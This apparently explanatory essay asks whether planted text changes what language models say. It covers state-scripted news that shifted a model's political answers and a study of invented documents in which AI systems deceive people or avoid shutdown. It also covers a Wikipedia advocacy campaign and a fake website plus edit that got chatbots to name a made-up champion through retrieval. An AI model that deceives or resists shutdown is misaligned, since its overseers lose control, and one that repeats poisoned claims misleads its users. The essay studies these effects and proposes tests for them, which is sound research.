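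After training on 6,400 government-scripted news articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on unscripted state-controlled news, or even on random Chinese web pages, also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

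The experiment made a shift easier to produce in two ways. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and post-training in English may do little to correct answers in Chinese. Still, the experiment shows that a few thousand consistent articles can be enough when a model has trained on little other text in that language.

Waight and colleagues also found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, shared long passages with state-coordinated news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most had spread by copying. Commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material. Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

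A government with that much control over a language's news has little need to infiltrate Wikipedia. A private manipulator can't publish half a million newspaper articles, so editing the main Wikipedia article on a subject is more attractive, but the evidence that this changes what models say is much weaker.

### Text about AI

Text about AI may also change how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, adding invented documents, about 1% of the data, about AI systems in difficult situations. In one version of the documents, the AI systems did what their developers would want, and in another they did things like deceive people or avoid being shut down. The researchers then asked each model which of two actions it would take in similar situations.

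A model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. On questions from textbooks that the invented documents didn't cover, the documents about badly behaved AI had no effect, but those about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 40% to 6%. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. The model trained on bad examples also chose it less than 34% of the time.

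The two kinds of document may have differed in effect because the corpus already had plenty of text about dangerous AI, so more of it taught the model little, while detailed stories of AI systems choosing well were new. That would fit the idea that planted text works best where there is little other text on the subject. The researchers mention that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

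The good examples also worked when they were added in the last 1% of training. Adding 500 million tokens of them then cut the rate after post-training to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for ten times as much text spread throughout training.

The 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents were more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's data pool. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and choosing between two actions on a test is different from acting in the world. The experiment gives no evidence that a few edits to Wikipedia's articles on AI would change a model's behavior.

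### The animal-welfare edits

In the only study of a real Wikipedia campaign's effect on models, Brazilek and colleagues examined the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' 125 edits. Their three methods all showed that the edits were relevant to questions about animal welfare, but none showed that the edits had changed the answers of a model people use.

The first method was TrackStar, which estimates how each piece of text would change a model's weights and compares this with the change that a question would produce. Text that pushes the weights in a similar direction gets a high score. The researchers paired each of 36 edited sections about animal welfare with another section of the same article, then scored them all on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the edited sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring sections on average. For 90 other questions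 about the same companies and politicians, they made up 52%, about what chance would produce.

One would expect roughly the same result from any text about animal welfare. The method can score a section whether or not the model trained on it, so a high score doesn't show that the edits were in Llama 3.1's training data.

For the second method, MAGIC, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 texts from the edits and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia. They then estimated how much worse the model would have predicted each answer without each text, and repeated this for five training orders. The ten most influential texts for animal-welfare questions were edits every time, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. The most influential edits contained dated, specific details, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027.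 Vague statements of a politician's position had less influence.

MAGIC measures an effect of training, but its comparison with random Wikipedia text was an easy one. Text about caged hens should help a model answer questions about caged hens more than random text does. A better comparison would use animal-welfare text that the group hadn't written, as the researchers suggest for future work.

For the third method, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model only on the edits and another only on the random text. They then measured each copy's perplexity on animal-welfare text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The copy trained on the edits scored 8.4, which is 32% lower than the other copy's 12.4 and 29% lower than the original model's 11.9.

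In their methods section, Brazilek and colleagues describe testing each model on the same two sets of text they had used for training, although they call the test text "held-out" in their abstract. Some of the improvement is therefore probably memorisation. A model can also become better at predicting campaigners' prose without becoming more likely to express their views. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure a chatbot's responses in conversation.

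### Do the edits already shape leading models?

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect in a leading model would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. They calculate that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 15 times as much competing text as one trained on 1 trillion. They then divide by three because developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and by three again because models train on it several times, which leaves a factor of about 1.7.

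Using both threes seems to count the same thing twice, because The Pile's weight of three for Wikipedia meant three passes. Dividing by three only once gives a factor of five. The same calculation with Olmo 3's 0.68 passes gives about 22.

A bigger problem is that the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the edits at the end of training, when they made up all or about half of the text, instead of mixing them into a trillion-token corpus. If the 118 texts average 200 tokens, then at 6.4 passes they would account for about 150,000 of Soofi S's 26.7 trillion training tokens, or one in 180 million. The loss of influence may be smaller than that suggests, because the number of planted tokens can matter more than their share, but the experiments provide no basis for estimating the loss at a factor of two to five.

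The researchers also point out that news reports and campaigners' websites repeat many of the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. This makes it more likely that a model will learn about a supermarket's broken promise on eggs, but the model might have learned about it without the edits. To find out what the edits contributed, someone would have to train a model without them.

The edits may still have had an effect. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, 100,000 to 260,000 planted tokens about one pair of companies shifted a pretrained model by 6 to 10 points. The edits might together provide a similar number of tokens, but spread over more than 100 companies, politicians and other subjects, with only about 1,300 tokens on each. An effect seems most plausible where an article has little other content, and the group's addition made up most of the content on some of the pages.

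### Recruited editors

Critics have also objected to the campaign itself. Wikipedia forbids recruiting people to influence its decisions, a practice its editors call meatpuppetry. Supporters of the group reply that the rule covers bringing allies into disputes and votes, not inviting volunteers to write about a subject. They seem right about ordinary additions. But the rule would apply if another editor removed a section on hens and several members argued for restoring it without mentioning that they belonged to the same group.

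Another objection is that Wikipedia is supposed to be neutral and shouldn't be used to promote a cause. The group's supporters say that its edits are factual, come from reliable sources and make articles more balanced. That may be true when the group adds to a long article on a fast-food chain that said nothing about animals. The argument is weaker when the addition makes up most of an article about a company or politician known mainly for other things.

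### The invented championship

Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, got several leading chatbots to name him as the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a card game with no known world championship. Stoner registered a website for about $12, posted a fake press release there, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the site. This took about 20 minutes. The paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until Stoner published an account of the experiment. Someone then removed it within minutes.

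Stoner deliberately targeted retrieval, choosing a question that perhaps ten web pages could help to answer. The chatbots looked up the Wikipedia article and the website, which seemed to confirm each other because Stoner had written both. The result therefore doesn't prove that one Wikipedia edit can change a model. Stoner also predicted that models trained on the article would learn the false title, but didn't test this.

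Several simple tests could separate the two routes:

| Test | If the answer comes from retrieval | If it comes from training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with web search turned off | The model doesn't give it | The model still gives it |
| Remove the pages, then ask again | It disappears once search results update | It remains |
| Compare models trained before and after the edit, without search | Neither gives it | Only the later model gives it |

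The safest way to turn off search is to run a downloadable model on a computer with no internet connection, because a chatbot's operator may supply extra information that users can't see. Training data and search results can also influence an answer at the same time, so getting the same answer without search doesn't show that search had no influence on the original one.

These tests work well for Stoner's title because no model would produce it by chance. A slant is harder to trace. If a chatbot describes the chemical supplier as responsible, it may have learned this from the edited article, or it may describe most companies that way. To tell which, an investigator would need to ask the chatbot the same questions about similar companies whose articles nobody had slanted.

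Stoner's account complicates any later test, because models trained since its publication may have learned to connect Stoner with the championship from the very article explaining that the championship was fake.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

In the cleanest experiment, a developer would train two models on the same corpus in the same order, but give one the Wikipedia articles with slanted edits and the other the versions from just before those edits. Any consistent difference between the models' answers would then come from the edits. Nobody would need to make new edits to Wikipedia, because investigators have already exposed many slanted ones that lasted for years, such as the AGRA deletions, and the page histories contain each article with and without them.

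The developer would have to give both models realistic pretraining, including the usual late phase, and full post-training. Researchers would then turn off search, ask ordinary questions and collect free-form answers. People who didn't know which model had written each answer would judge whether it was slanted. Researchers would also ask about unchanged articles to measure how much the two models differ by chance.

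The experiment should include several hundred articles rather than one famous case, group them by how much other text in the corpus covers each subject, and separate additions from deletions. Deleting a fact about a well-covered company may have little effect because the model can learn it elsewhere, but the chemical supplier's article may be the only text that mentions the fine.

Small effects also require many answers. For outcomes near 50%, a standard approximation is:

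answers needed from each model = 4 ÷ (difference)²

Detecting a 5-percentage-point shift takes about 1,600 answers from each model, and detecting the 2.6-point shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model takes about 5,900. The true numbers would be higher because answers about the same article aren't independent.

The developer should also repeat the training, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip for each of their models. Training three such models with the edits and three without would take 120,000 hours, or about $300,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. That cost is high for a university but very low for a leading AI company, which could run a larger version. Starting all the models from the same checkpoint just before the late phase would cost much less, but would miss whatever they learned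 from Wikipedia earlier.

Patient outsiders could test leading models without a developer's help. Volunteers could find several hundred accurate, useful facts about obscure subjects in printed books that aren't online. With the agreement of Wikipedia's editors, they would openly add a random half to Wikipedia and hold back the rest. When new models came out, the volunteers would ask them about all the facts with search turned off. If the models knew the added facts more often than the others, the edits must have reached them, directly or through copies on other sites.

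This would test the whole route from an edit to a finished chatbot, but it would show only whether models learn new facts, and a slight change in emphasis might be harder to pick up. The wait could also be long, since a developer might still be using a copy of Wikipedia from before the edits.
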